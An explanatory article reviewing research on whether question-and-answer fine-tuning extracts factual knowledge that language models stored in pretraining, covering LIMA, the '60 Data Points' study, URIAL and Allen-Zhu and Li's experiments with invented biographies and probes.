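# Does question-and-answer training extract knowledge a language model already has?

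## What it means for a model to store a fact and to answer a question about it

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes in a passage as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, until its predictions fit a large body of documents. Many of those documents state facts, and the model predicts them better if its weights store those facts. But people usually ask a language model questions rather than give it documents to finish, so developers train it further on a much smaller set of questions and answers. A widely held view is that this further training adds few facts and instead makes facts from the documents available as answers.

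A model might need the extra round of training because it can learn to complete a sentence without being able to answer a question about the fact it states. For example, a model trained on a biography containing "Abraham Lincoln was born in Hodgenville" can finish that sentence when given its opening words. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that the same model might still fail on the question "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?". Both prompts have the same answer, but only the first matches the words that came before "Hodgenville" in training. The model can complete the biography by linking those words to "Hodgenville", with no usable link from Lincoln's name to the town. Allen-Zhu and Li deliberately produced this failure in small models trained on invented biographies.

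Large commercial models have a milder version of the problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored ("encoded", in their term) if the model usually produced it after seeing the roughly hundred words of the article that led up to it, either by continuing the passage or by answering a question placed at the end. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered each of four questions about it without the article, two of them asked in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they didn't write out any reasoning first. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, since a model had to succeed on only one of two prompts for a fact to count as stored, but on all four questions for it to count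 as known. The scoring can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of its stored facts even on questions asked in the same direction as the article.

### Stages of training and ways of asking

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents and has not been trained to act as an assistant. If it is given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as a quiz sheet would.

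Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and adds a correction to some of the model's weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 by 768 matrix, which has 589,824 entries, a rank-8 correction has 12,288 trainable numbers. QA data is a fine-tuning dataset in which each example is a question and its answer.

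In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the real question, and the model picks up the format from them without changing its weights. In closed-book question answering, the model cannot consult documents or search, so any correct answer must come from its weights or from a guess.

### From filling blanks to answering questions

Early tests of factual knowledge had models complete sentences rather than answer questions. BERT, a Google model from 2018, learned by filling in words blanked out of sentences, and Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues tested it the same way in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They wrote facts as sentences with one word missing ("Dante was born in ___") and said that a model knows a fact if it can predict the missing word. On 34,039 facts covering 41 relations, such as birthplace and official language, the larger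 BERT model ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time. Always giving the most frequent answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%.

Petroni and colleagues treated their 32.3% as a lower bound on the facts BERT stores, because a different sentence might have brought out a fact that theirs missed. *60 Data Points are Sufficient to Fine-Tune LLMs for Question-Answering* (2024), for example, lists more than twenty templates for a birthplace alone, including "first drew breath in". Petroni and colleagues also warned that BERT might have learned which words tend to occur together without "understanding" the sentences behind them. If some of the 32.3% comes from such associations, the score is not a safe lower bound on stored facts.

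A year later, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) moved to real questions in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. They named the task closed-book question answering, after exams that students take without notes. They fine-tuned T5, another Google model pretrained to fill in missing text, to answer from the question alone. The 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 60.5% on the test set of TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, when its pretraining included an extra stage of filling in names and dates blanked out of Wikipedia sentences. It scored 50.1% with the same QA training but without the extra stage.

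That ten-point gain is good evidence that pretraining affects the answers, since the extra stage contained no quiz questions. It doesn't show whether T5 had stored more facts or the same facts in a form that was easier to retrieve.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, turned the idea into a general claim about assistants. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, meaning the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If that is right, they reasoned, a small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 prompts and responses, three quarters of them from websites such as Stack Exchange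 and wikiHow. Crowd workers then compared its responses with those of other assistants on 300 new prompts. In 43% of cases they judged LIMA's response equal to GPT-4's or better; against Google's Bard the figure was 58%. (The versions of GPT-4 and Bard date from April 2023.)

Researchers have since disagreed about what the hypothesis claims. A simpler problem with the evidence for it is that raters chose the response they preferred, and nobody scored factual accuracy. The prompts included requests for parenting advice, a recipe and a comedy routine. In a sample dialogue in the paper, LIMA refers to Neil Armstrong's first step on the Moon, then a few turns later writes a short fictional essay in which Buzz Aldrin steps out ahead of him. A rater who enjoys the essay could easily miss the contradiction. The crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time, but two raters can both prefer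 a fluent response that contains a mistake.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's outputs. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the same kind of training brought no improvement over the base model on Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search-engine queries with short answers from Wikipedia. The fine-tuned models had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised manner without becoming more accurate. This weakens LIMA's evidence, because people can prefer a model's responses even when its knowledge hasn't improved, but it fits rather well with LIMA's hypothesis that fine-tuning changes a model's style and not its knowledge.

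Raters notice some factual errors. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, planted factual errors in one of two long answers and asked people which was better. The raters called a tie in 18% of cases. In the rest, they chose the answer without planted errors 76.8% of the time, which is about 63% of all cases. That is better than chance, but such ratings are a poor way to measure what a model knows.

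Presentation also seems to influence which answers people prefer. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. After controlling for which model wrote each answer, its length and other measured features, a one-standard-deviation lead in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and a similar lead in variety of vocabulary with 17% higher odds. This may not be pure bias, since good answers may also be well laid out. Either way, users' votes depend only partly on the facts in an answer.

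### Extraction, teaching and guessing

Gudibande and colleagues had one more result, and it bears directly on QA data. When they fine-tuned on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, accuracy on that benchmark rose sharply and came close to ChatGPT's own. So QA data did something that general chat data had not. A benchmark score alone can't say what, because a correct answer after QA training has three possible explanations:

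- Extraction: the weights already held the fact from pretraining, and the QA training made it answerable.
- Teaching: the QA data contained the fact, and the model learned it there.
- Guessing: the model gave an answer that questions of this kind usually have, and it happened to be right.

Question-and-answer training itself teaches models more of the answers than one might expect. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, compared the test questions of three popular benchmarks with their training questions. In Natural Questions, 32.5% of the sampled test questions had a paraphrase in the training set, usually one that differed by a word or two. For 63.6% of test questions, the answer was also the answer to a training question. They then broke down the scores of existing closed-book models, including Roberts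 and colleagues' T5, by these kinds of overlap, and also tested a simple program that finds the most similar training question and returns its answer.

| Accuracy on Natural Questions (%) | All questions | Question repeated from training | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters, with extra pretraining | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
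| Most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART, a smaller model from Facebook, did no better overall than the lookup program, which stores only the training set. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) reports the same pattern for BART on WebQuestions, another set of search queries. Of BART's 609 correct answers there, 604 also occurred among the training answers. The other 5 were recombinations of words from training answers and the question.

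T5 looks better, but the overlap rates imply that roughly seven in ten of its correct answers were to questions it had seen in some wording during fine-tuning. It may have stored many of those facts before fine-tuning, but the total score of 36.6% doesn't show whether it did.

Held-out facts remove this uncertainty. They appear in the test questions but in none of the fine-tuning examples, so fine-tuning can't have taught them to the model. The last two columns of the table meet that condition, and T5 still scores more than twice as well where the answer had occurred in training. Part of the difference is probably due to difficulty, because Lewis and colleagues note that common answers, such as countries, are less likely to end up in the final column. Guessing could also explain some of it, because a model that has seen likely answers in training can choose among them.

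A model can still guess some held-out facts from patterns in the training facts. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, fitted two very simple statistical models, neither with any pretraining, to a set of training facts and tested them on the held-out facts from Petroni and colleagues' benchmark. The first always gave the most common training answer for each relation and scored 17.3%. The second, a classifier that also used the words in the subject's name, scored 24.6% overall and about 60% on some relations, because names often contain clues to the answer. An organisation with "football" in its name usually belongs to FIFA, for example, and BMW makes the BMW M Coupe.

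A baseline like this limits how much of a model's accuracy guessing can explain. If the best possible guesser gets 25% of held-out facts right and a trained model gets 45%, at least 20 points come from something other than guessing. Zhong and colleagues applied the idea to their own method, which keeps BERT's weights fixed and uses 800 training facts per relation to learn the input vectors that produce the most correct answers. It raised the smaller BERT model's accuracy from 31.1% with handwritten sentences to 48.6%. But the method also found some correct answers in a copy of BERT with random weights, where there was nothing to extract. So they classed a fact as "easy" if it could be predicted by the name-based classifier or by a BERT fine-tuned after its weights or its word representations had been randomised. The learned inputs raised accuracy from 41.5% to 75.6% on the easy facts and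 from 24.3% to 33.0% on the remaining 23,493. The gain of about nine points on the remaining facts is better evidence of extraction than the overall gain of 17.5 points.

Even they are open to doubt, because the ceiling is set by what a randomised network can guess, and pretraining supplies clues that such a network lacks. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored where she was born, or because the name sounds Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, completes correctly and that other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. It judged that 510 of the completions probably relied on surface cues of this kind. For 365, the subject was so obscure, judging by Wikipedia page views, that the model was unlikely to have memorised the fact.

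With real people and places, some clue of this sort can always remain. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by inventing people and choosing each person's birthplace at random, so that the name gave no clue to it. They then asked the model about people who appeared in the biographies but not in the QA data.

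## How few question-and-answer examples are enough

If the superficial alignment hypothesis holds for factual questions, a model should need very little QA data. In *60 Data Points are Sufficient to Fine-Tune LLMs for Question-Answering*, Ye, Yang and colleagues tested this on facts about real people and places and concluded that 60 examples are enough, five on each of twelve topics. Their experiment is good evidence that most of the correct answers come from pretraining. It can't show how much the 60 examples contributed, because the paper gives no scores for the same questions before fine-tuning.

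### Scoring how well a model stores a fact

Ye and colleagues first measured what each base model had stored. They wrote 21 unfinished sentences for each topic. For the fact that Painblanc is in France, these include "Painblanc is located in" and "The place Painblanc calls home is". They had the model complete each sentence ten times, with some randomness in word selection so the completions could differ. The memory score is the share of the 210 completions that contain the expected answer. If 147 contain "France", the score is 0.70.

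They then sorted the facts into five levels, and a score of 0.70 falls in the fourth:

| Memory level | Memory score | Correct completions out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | above 0, up to 0.25 | 1–52 |
| 2 | above 0.25, up to 0.50 | 53–105 |
| 3 | above 0.50, up to 0.75 | 106–157 |
| 4 | above 0.75 | 158–210 |

The score is rough at the low end. A single lucky completion raises a fact to level 1, while a fact at level 0 may still be in the weights, because some of the sentences are odd enough to prompt a wrong completion. For example, "If you look where X is, you'll see" could introduce a view as easily as a region.

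### Sixty examples or thousands

The facts came from EntityQuestions, a dataset that Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*. It covers 24 kinds of fact from Wikidata, a public database, and uses a fixed template to turn each fact into a question ("Where was Arve Furset born?"). Every fact has a supporting sentence in Wikipedia, so most of them were probably in a language model's pretraining data.

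For *60 Data Points*, Ye and colleagues trained on 12 topics that they describe as location-related, such as birthplaces and headquarters. They tested on 11,546 held-out facts from the same topics and on 9,660 facts from the other 12, such as spouses, authors and record labels. The four base models were Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3-8B, and Alibaba's Qwen-2-7B. Each training set contained facts from one memory level only, and its size ranged from 60 to every available fact at that level. (The pool for all five levels held 92,435.)

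On the location topics, every model did better with smaller training sets than with 960 examples or the full set. Most were at or near their best with 60 examples, which change the weights only four times in one pass with 16 examples per batch.

The table gives Qwen-2-7B's accuracy on held-out location facts after training on 60 examples. Each row is a different training set, and each column is a different memory level of the held-out facts.

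| Level of the training facts | Level 0 (%) | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) | Level 4 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.85 | 34.88 | 57.84 | 66.17 | 72.70 | 47.89 |
| 1 | 6.49 | 39.40 | 60.68 | 69.50 | 70.57 | 49.33 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 26.15 | 80.16 | 83.14 | 85.30 | 55.02 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 21.58 | 82.01 | 92.34 | 95.48 | 58.38 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 19.55 | 80.48 | 90.84 | 96.00 | 57.42 |

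After training on level-3 facts, the model answered 82.01% of the questions about level-2 facts, although the base model had completed each of those facts correctly at most half of the time. The trained model answered only 0.48% of the questions about level-0 facts. This is roughly what we would expect if the training extracts existing knowledge, since the model could answer questions about facts it could already complete and almost no others.

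In all four models, training on level-0 facts left accuracy on level-4 facts, the best-stored ones, between 9 and 23 points below the best result. Qwen-2-7B, for example, scored 72.70% on level-4 facts after training on level-0 facts, against 95.48% after training on level-3 facts. One likely reason is that level-0 examples train a model to give answers for which it has no basis.

After this training, Qwen-2-7B answered 7.85% of the level-0 questions. On the other 12 topics, it answered only 0.73% after the same training, so it may have learned what kind of answer to give to location questions rather than recalled hidden facts. Two of the location topics use the same question, "Where is X located?", though they come from different Wikidata relations, and a few examples could show a model how specific its answers should be.

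The choice of examples also matters more than the paper's title suggests. When Ye and colleagues trained three of the models on the same 60 facts, LLaMA-3-8B scored within 1.5 points of its best average, but LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-2-7B scored 14.3 and 13.4 points below theirs. So 60 examples are enough if they suit the model, but finding suitable ones took 210 completions per fact.

### A follow-up with larger models

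In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on five LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They kept ten of the training topics and moved manufacturers and sports positions, which aren't really locations, to the second test. They also accepted alternative names for some answers, such as "USA" for the dataset's "United States of America".

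This time, the LLaMA-3 models improved as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples and tended to get worse after that. The LLaMA-2 models performed best at other sizes. Sixty is therefore not a fixed threshold, though a few hundred examples still did better than tens of thousands.

Ye and colleagues report that models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than models trained on 240. More QA data does not seem to be harmful in itself, because the effect depended heavily on the training facts. In one set of LLaMA-3-8B models, the larger number of examples cut average accuracy from 55.3% to 45.0% when the facts were at level 0. Accuracy barely changed at level 2 (from 59.3% to 58.8%) and rose slightly at level 4 (from 54.0% to 55.2%).

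All these averages give each memory level equal weight, which makes the models look more accurate than they are. For LLaMA-3-8B, 63% of the location test facts were at levels 0 and 1. After training on 1,920 level-2 facts, it averaged 57.5% across the levels, but its accuracy is about 44% if every question counts equally. A small QA set was enough for the model to answer most questions about facts it had stored well, but those facts made up well under half of the test.

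In the follow-up, Ye and colleagues also took the models trained on 1,920 examples and reset the 20% of weights that had changed most to their original values. Accuracy on the location topics rose by between 1 and 10 points in all five LLaMA-3-8B models. The reset removed about 92% of the total change, so most of the change from fine-tuning was not helping the models answer. The 92% figure needs some caution because they measured each change relative to the weight's original size, so a weight that started near zero counts as heavily changed after a very small shift.

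A model may need more examples to reproduce other kinds of stored text. *Memorization* (2025) tested how closely Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce books. The version trained as an assistant reproduced almost nothing at first, but after fine-tuning on 500 or more samples, its output moved noticeably closer to the text of five books. The base model hardly changed. Apparently, the assistant version still stored text that its earlier training had stopped it from reproducing.

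### What the sixty examples added

Level-2 facts rose from at most 50% correct completions to 82% correct answers, but fine-tuning may not explain the whole gain. The model picked its words partly at random for the memory score, but the final test used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. A base model that gives the right city 40% of the time and each of six wrong cities 10% of the time would have a memory score of 0.40, yet with greedy decoding it would give the right city every time without any training. The memory score may also be lower because some of its 21 sentences are awkward, while the test used a single plain question.

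*60 Data Points* doesn't report the base model's few-shot accuracy on the same questions, which would be a fair comparison. Ye and colleagues avoided few-shot prompts when sorting the facts because the results depend on which examples the prompt contains. That is a reasonable argument against using them for the memory score, but a baseline is still needed.

The 2025 follow-up comes close to a comparison with an untuned model. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's general assistant version of the model, averaged 53.8% on the location topics, while the best of Ye and colleagues' models trained on a random mix of facts averaged 58.7%. On the other topics, the two scored about the same, at 54.1% and 53.9%. Training on location questions therefore added about five points on those questions but didn't improve results on other topics. However, Meta had already given its model a lot of other training, so this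 doesn't show how an untuned base model would do.

### How much the models could have guessed

For example, a model might guess which country Painblanc is in because the name looks French. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) lists country among the kinds of fact where models seem to use such clues. Unlike Petroni and colleagues' study, *60 Data Points* has no guessing baseline.

Zhong and colleagues used weak guessers to separate easy facts from hard ones in their benchmark. Together, the guessers could predict 14% of the country facts and 21% of the country-of-origin facts, which gives a rough idea of how much can be guessed. A pretrained model can probably guess more, since its training text covers many more examples, such as French villages.

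The memory score also doesn't filter out guesses. Saynova and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, two of the models that Ye and colleagues used, unfinished sentences with invented names, so the models couldn't have stored anything about the subjects. The models still produced thousands of predictions that stayed among their three most likely answers across five or more wordings. A high score over 21 sentences could also come from consistent guessing.

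Guessing from names could produce the pattern in the Qwen-2-7B table. A French village with a French name would get a high memory score and then a correct answer, while a Canadian village with a French name might score zero and then get a wrong answer. The link between completions and answers would look just as strong, even though the model had stored neither village's location.

Overlap between training and test answers is less of a concern with only 60 examples. The benchmarks in which Lewis and colleagues found large overlap have between 3,778 and about 79,000 training questions. A set of 60 examples has at most five different answers per topic. One of those might be a common answer, such as the United States, and make the model more likely to give it, but five answers can't include most of the correct ones. The full training sets contained far more answers to copy, and the models did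 worse when trained on them.

The other 12 topics provide better evidence against both explanations. After training on 60 examples about level-3 location facts, Qwen-2-7B correctly answered 0.37% of the level-0 questions on these topics, 70.27% at level 2, 85.69% at level 3 and 88.00% at level 4. The training answers were nearly all places, so they could hardly help the model name an author or a spouse.

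The answers for some of these topics are also hard to guess. *Inside-Out* (2025) searched the 24 kinds of fact in EntityQuestions for those that are hard to guess and have a single clear answer, and chose spouse, author, record label and manufacturer. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) uses the same four and explains that a model can fall back on a common profession far more easily than on a person's name. Of these four, only manufacturer was among the 12 training topics in 2024. Even a manufacturer can be obvious from the product, as *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) shows with the Apple Watch.

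The second test included spouse, author and record label, but Ye and colleagues pooled the results with those for occupation, music genre and language, which have far fewer likely answers. High accuracy on the three hard topics alone would be much stronger evidence of extraction.

### Answering without question-and-answer training

If QA training mainly gets a model to respond in the right way, a prompt might do the same. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) left the weights of base models unchanged and put a general description of a helpful assistant and three worked examples in front of every question. The examples were always the same, so they could not supply the answers. This method, URIAL, adds about 1,000 tokens to each prompt.

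GPT-4 rated the factuality of the responses from 1 to 5. With a bare template, LLaMA-2-7B scored 3.14. URIAL raised this to 4.16, close to the 4.26 of Meta's fine-tuned chat version. The base model Mistral-7B scored 4.50 with URIAL, ahead of its official fine-tuned version at 4.29. In one case, the fine-tuned version's output wrongly stated that Facebook had not changed its name, while the base model's output with URIAL stated that it had become Meta.

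These ratings are an imperfect measure of recall. LLaMA-2-7B scored only 3.56 with examples written in a plainer style, although restyling the examples adds no facts to the weights. The fuller style may have led the model to state more of what it had stored, since its average response grew from 87 words to 200. GPT-4 may also have rated better-presented responses as more factual.

Lin and colleagues also compared base and fine-tuned models token by token. They had the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B write a response, then checked at each point which token the base model would have chosen after the same text. The two models agreed on 77.7% of tokens, and 92.2% of the chat version's tokens were among the base model's three most likely choices. The differences were mostly words such as "However" and "Thank", or the openings of refusals. In a response about the smallest dog breed, "Chihuahua" was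 the base model's first choice too. But the base model was continuing the chat version's text, so the comparison doesn't show that it would have reached the answer alone.

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2-7B on the responses from the LIMA dataset without the questions, so nothing in the training linked a request to its response. An automated judge preferred this model to one trained on the full pairs 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won 2.4% of the time against the same pair-trained model. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) also found that training on responses alone comes close to training on pairs.

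The base model already seems to link requests to their responses. LLaMA-2-7B gave a request's real response a higher probability than a response to some other request in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on request-response pairs. The base model fails to answer because it assigns a higher probability to other text, such as a further question, than to any response. Training on responses raises the probability of all of them, so the one that best matches the request becomes the most probable text.

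Fine-tuning can get a model to answer general requests even when the example responses would be unsuitable answers to them. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on single tasks and then gave it general requests. The model won 23.7% of comparisons after training on school mathematics and 22.9% after training on poems. When asked for a tiramisu recipe, the mathematics model wrote a mostly ordinary one. Training on chess games didn't work, and the model won only 2.1% of comparisons.

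Lin and colleagues' token counts don't show how hard it is to find the few tokens that need to change. In a blog post on *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt compares this to chess, where a strong program might agree with a weak one on 95% of moves and the other 5% could still be very hard to work out. To test whether simple changes would be enough, Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules by hand and applied them to the base model's probabilities. The rules make the end of the response steadily more likely, discourage repetition, and adjust the probabilities of 15 tokens. The base model with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons without further training.

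These experiments suggest that a base model needs very little help to start answering questions, which would explain why 60 QA examples work so well. As with LIMA, though, the judge compared whole responses and didn't check individual facts.

The base models may also have already been trained on instructions and responses. Many developers now include them in pretraining, and Meta has not ruled this out for LLaMA-2. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the response-only experiment with OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included such data, and the resulting model won 43.7% of comparisons. But OLMo's training text still came largely from the web, where many pages consist of questions followed by answers.

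## When memorised facts cannot be extracted

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on 300,000 questions, and it still couldn't answer new ones about text it had memorised almost perfectly. In *60 Data Points*, sixty questions were enough to train models to answer from their web pretraining data. The difference probably comes from the pretraining text. A well-known fact appears on the web in many wordings, whereas each fact in Allen-Zhu and Li's text appeared in a single sentence, repeated hundreds of times. When they varied the wording and order of the text, the same kind of question-and-answer training brought accuracy close to 100%.

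### A hundred thousand invented people

A model that correctly answers "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" may have extracted the answer from a biography it was trained on, or it may have been trained on a quiz page containing the same question. Filtering such pages out of web text isn't reliable, because the filter could miss a rewording or a French version. Allen-Zhu and Li instead generated all the training text and trained their models from scratch, so they knew that a model had never been trained on questions about the people in the test.

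The study used 100,000 invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. A program chose the first five at random and independently. The work city was always where the employer had its headquarters. Since 13.7% of the employers had their headquarters in New York, a model could get about that share of work cities right by always answering "New York, NY".

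In the basic dataset, each person had one six-sentence biography, which gave the attributes in the order above. The program picked each sentence from around 50 templates. Anya Briar Forger's biography, for example, began with her birth on October 2, 1996, and ended with her job at Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Only the first sentence contained her name, and the others called her "she".

The main experiment had three steps:

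1. A GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters learned to predict the text of all 100,000 biographies, going through them about 540 times.
2. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned it on six questions and answers about each of 50,000 people.
3. They asked the same six questions about the other 50,000 people, the held-out group, and counted only exact matches as correct.

### Near-perfect memory, 9.7% accuracy

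After pretraining, the model predicted the first token of an attribute correctly more than 99% of the time when given the preceding part of the biography. Full fine-tuning also taught it nearly every answer about the 50,000 people in the QA data, but its accuracy on the held-out people averaged only 9.7%.

More than half of that came from the birth date, which the model got right for 33% of people. Guessing can't explain this, because there were 67,200 possible dates. The other five attributes averaged about 5%, and always answering "New York, NY" for the work city could account for roughly half of that. Unlike the other attributes, the birth date had the advantage of always coming straight after the name.

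The paper reports the accuracy without varied text as 0% in the abstract and also as near zero in the main text. Neither description fits the birth date. The 0% makes sense only as a rough summary of the attributes that came later in the biography, where accuracy was a few per cent.

Bigger models, longer training and different fine-tuning methods did not help. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with up to 682 million parameters, nearly 7,000 for every person, and for up to 1,350 passes through the biographies. They tried 25 LoRA settings and several versions of full fine-tuning. In a follow-up, they found similar results with a billion parameters and 20 million people. They also had a Llama model write more natural biographies from the same facts. When they trained on one of these biographies per person, accuracy on held-out people was 10.0%.

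The failure doesn't seem to come mainly from the model forgetting earlier knowledge during fine-tuning. LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, raised accuracy only slightly.

### Changing the text instead of the questions

Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the biographies but kept the QA training the same. The pretraining text now presented the same fact in several wordings or orders, which they call knowledge augmentation.

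| Pretraining text for each person | Accuracy on held-out people (%) |
|---|---|
| One biography, with the same sentence order for everyone | 9.7 |
| One biography, with a random sentence order | 4.4 |
| Five wordings, all in the same order | 41 |
| One wording in five random orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6 |

The number of training steps stayed the same, so a model with five biographies per person saw each biography only about a fifth as often. The gain therefore came from variety, not from more exposure to the facts. Translating the biographies into French also raised accuracy, to about 40%.

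When each person had only one biography, shuffling the facts lowered accuracy from 9.7% to 4.4%, probably because the birth date no longer came first for everyone. Each person's facts still appeared in a single order, which the model could memorise as before.

These results show that QA training doesn't extract every fact a model has stored. The models in the first and last rows of the table had both stored the biographies, by the usual test of sentence completion. They had the same architecture and received the same QA training, yet one could answer almost every question and the other almost none. Even a few hundred thousand more questions won't extract a fact that was stored in the wrong form.

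### What the model links a fact to

To find out how the model had stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict facts from the model's internal activations. They ran the frozen model on a biography and, at six points, each just before an attribute, used a probe to predict the attributes still to come. If a probe can identify the employer near the start of the biography, the model has linked the employer to the name, but if it succeeds only later, the link also depends on other text in the biography.

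With one biography per person, the probe could rarely identify the employer until just before it appeared in the text. After the birth date, birth city and university, the probe identified the employer's first token 2.4% of the time, compared with 1.5% for always choosing the most common one. Just before the employer appeared, accuracy rose to 99.5%. With five shuffled wordings of each biography, the probe scored 99.9% before the model had read any of the six attributes.

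The first model had learned something like "born on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT, therefore works at Meta". A model that relied on a rule like this never made a mistake in pretraining, because the birth date, birth city, university and major always came before the employer and together identified a person as reliably as a name does. These four facts have about 400 billion possible combinations, and there were only 100,000 people.

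The rule doesn't help the model answer "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", because the question gives her name and none of the four facts. The model would first have to work out her birth date, birth city, university and major, then use them to find the employer, before producing the first word of its answer. It could probably find the employer by reciting the biography from the beginning, but the QA data trains it to answer straight away. Fine-tuning can build a direct link from name to employer for the people in the QA data, because that data includes both, but it includes neither for the held-out people.

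Shuffling breaks the rule because the sentence about the employer sometimes comes first, leaving the model only the name to predict the employer from. This explains why shuffling helped more than rewording. With one wording in five orders, the probe identified the employer 97.0% of the time at the first point, compared with 5.5% for five wordings in a fixed order. Repeating the full name in every sentence also helped, even with a single biography in a fixed order, because it put the name right beside the employer. At the second point, after the birth date, the probe identified the employer 53.1% of the time with repeated names, compared with 1.2% without them.

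Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation by only partly shuffling the facts in each biography. They always put the birth date before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the work city, but varied the order of the pairs. The probes were then much better at predicting the second fact in a pair once the first had appeared. Even with fairly varied text, the model had linked some facts to their usual neighbour instead of to the person.

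They also ran probes on the name alone, without the biography. Across datasets, the probes' accuracy closely matched the model's accuracy on the questions. This is partly expected, because training a probe on some people's names and testing it on others resembles QA fine-tuning. But a probe doesn't have to understand a question or write an answer, so its failure makes it unlikely that the model had linked the name to the right facts and that only the question format got in the way.

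The problem also affects BERT-style models. Unlike models that process text from left to right, they can use the text on both sides of a blanked-out word, so they should be less sensitive to the order of the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such a model could answer questions about birth dates and majors but did badly on the other attributes, even with varied text. For example, it could predict a missing "Bellevue" from the "WA" beside it without linking the city to the person.

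### Putting the questions in from the start

Allen-Zhu and Li also tried mixed training, in which the model learns from the biographies of all 100,000 people and questions about half of them together from the start. With one biography per person, accuracy on questions about the other half was 86.6%, or 77.7% with the Llama-written biographies. Varying the text made much less difference than it did when the questions came afterwards.

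The model first learned the answers to the training questions, which then helped it memorise the biographies of the same people. It memorised the other biographies later, and its accuracy on questions about those people rose last. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who starts with past exam papers and uses the textbook to look up the answers.

A plausible reason for the success is that the questions force the model to link facts to names from the start. Once the model has learned to do that for half the people, it can store the other biographies in the same way. If so, the QA data changes how the model stores facts, whereas in fine-tuning it extracts facts that the model has already stored.

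Questions also made up 80% of the training tokens in this recipe. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a higher share of questions gave better results on held-out people, especially when the biographies were less varied. By comparison, about 2% of the original Llama's training tokens came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li describe mixed training as less practical than pretraining followed by fine-tuning.

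### Help from well-documented people

Few people have five biographies on the web, so models might be able to answer questions only about famous people. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 invented people, the "celebrities", each with five shuffled biographies. The original 100,000 still had one each, with the sentences in a random order. The QA data covered only the celebrities.

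Accuracy on the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With the Llama-written biographies, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Probes showed that the model now linked these people's attributes more directly to their names, although the training data about them had not changed.

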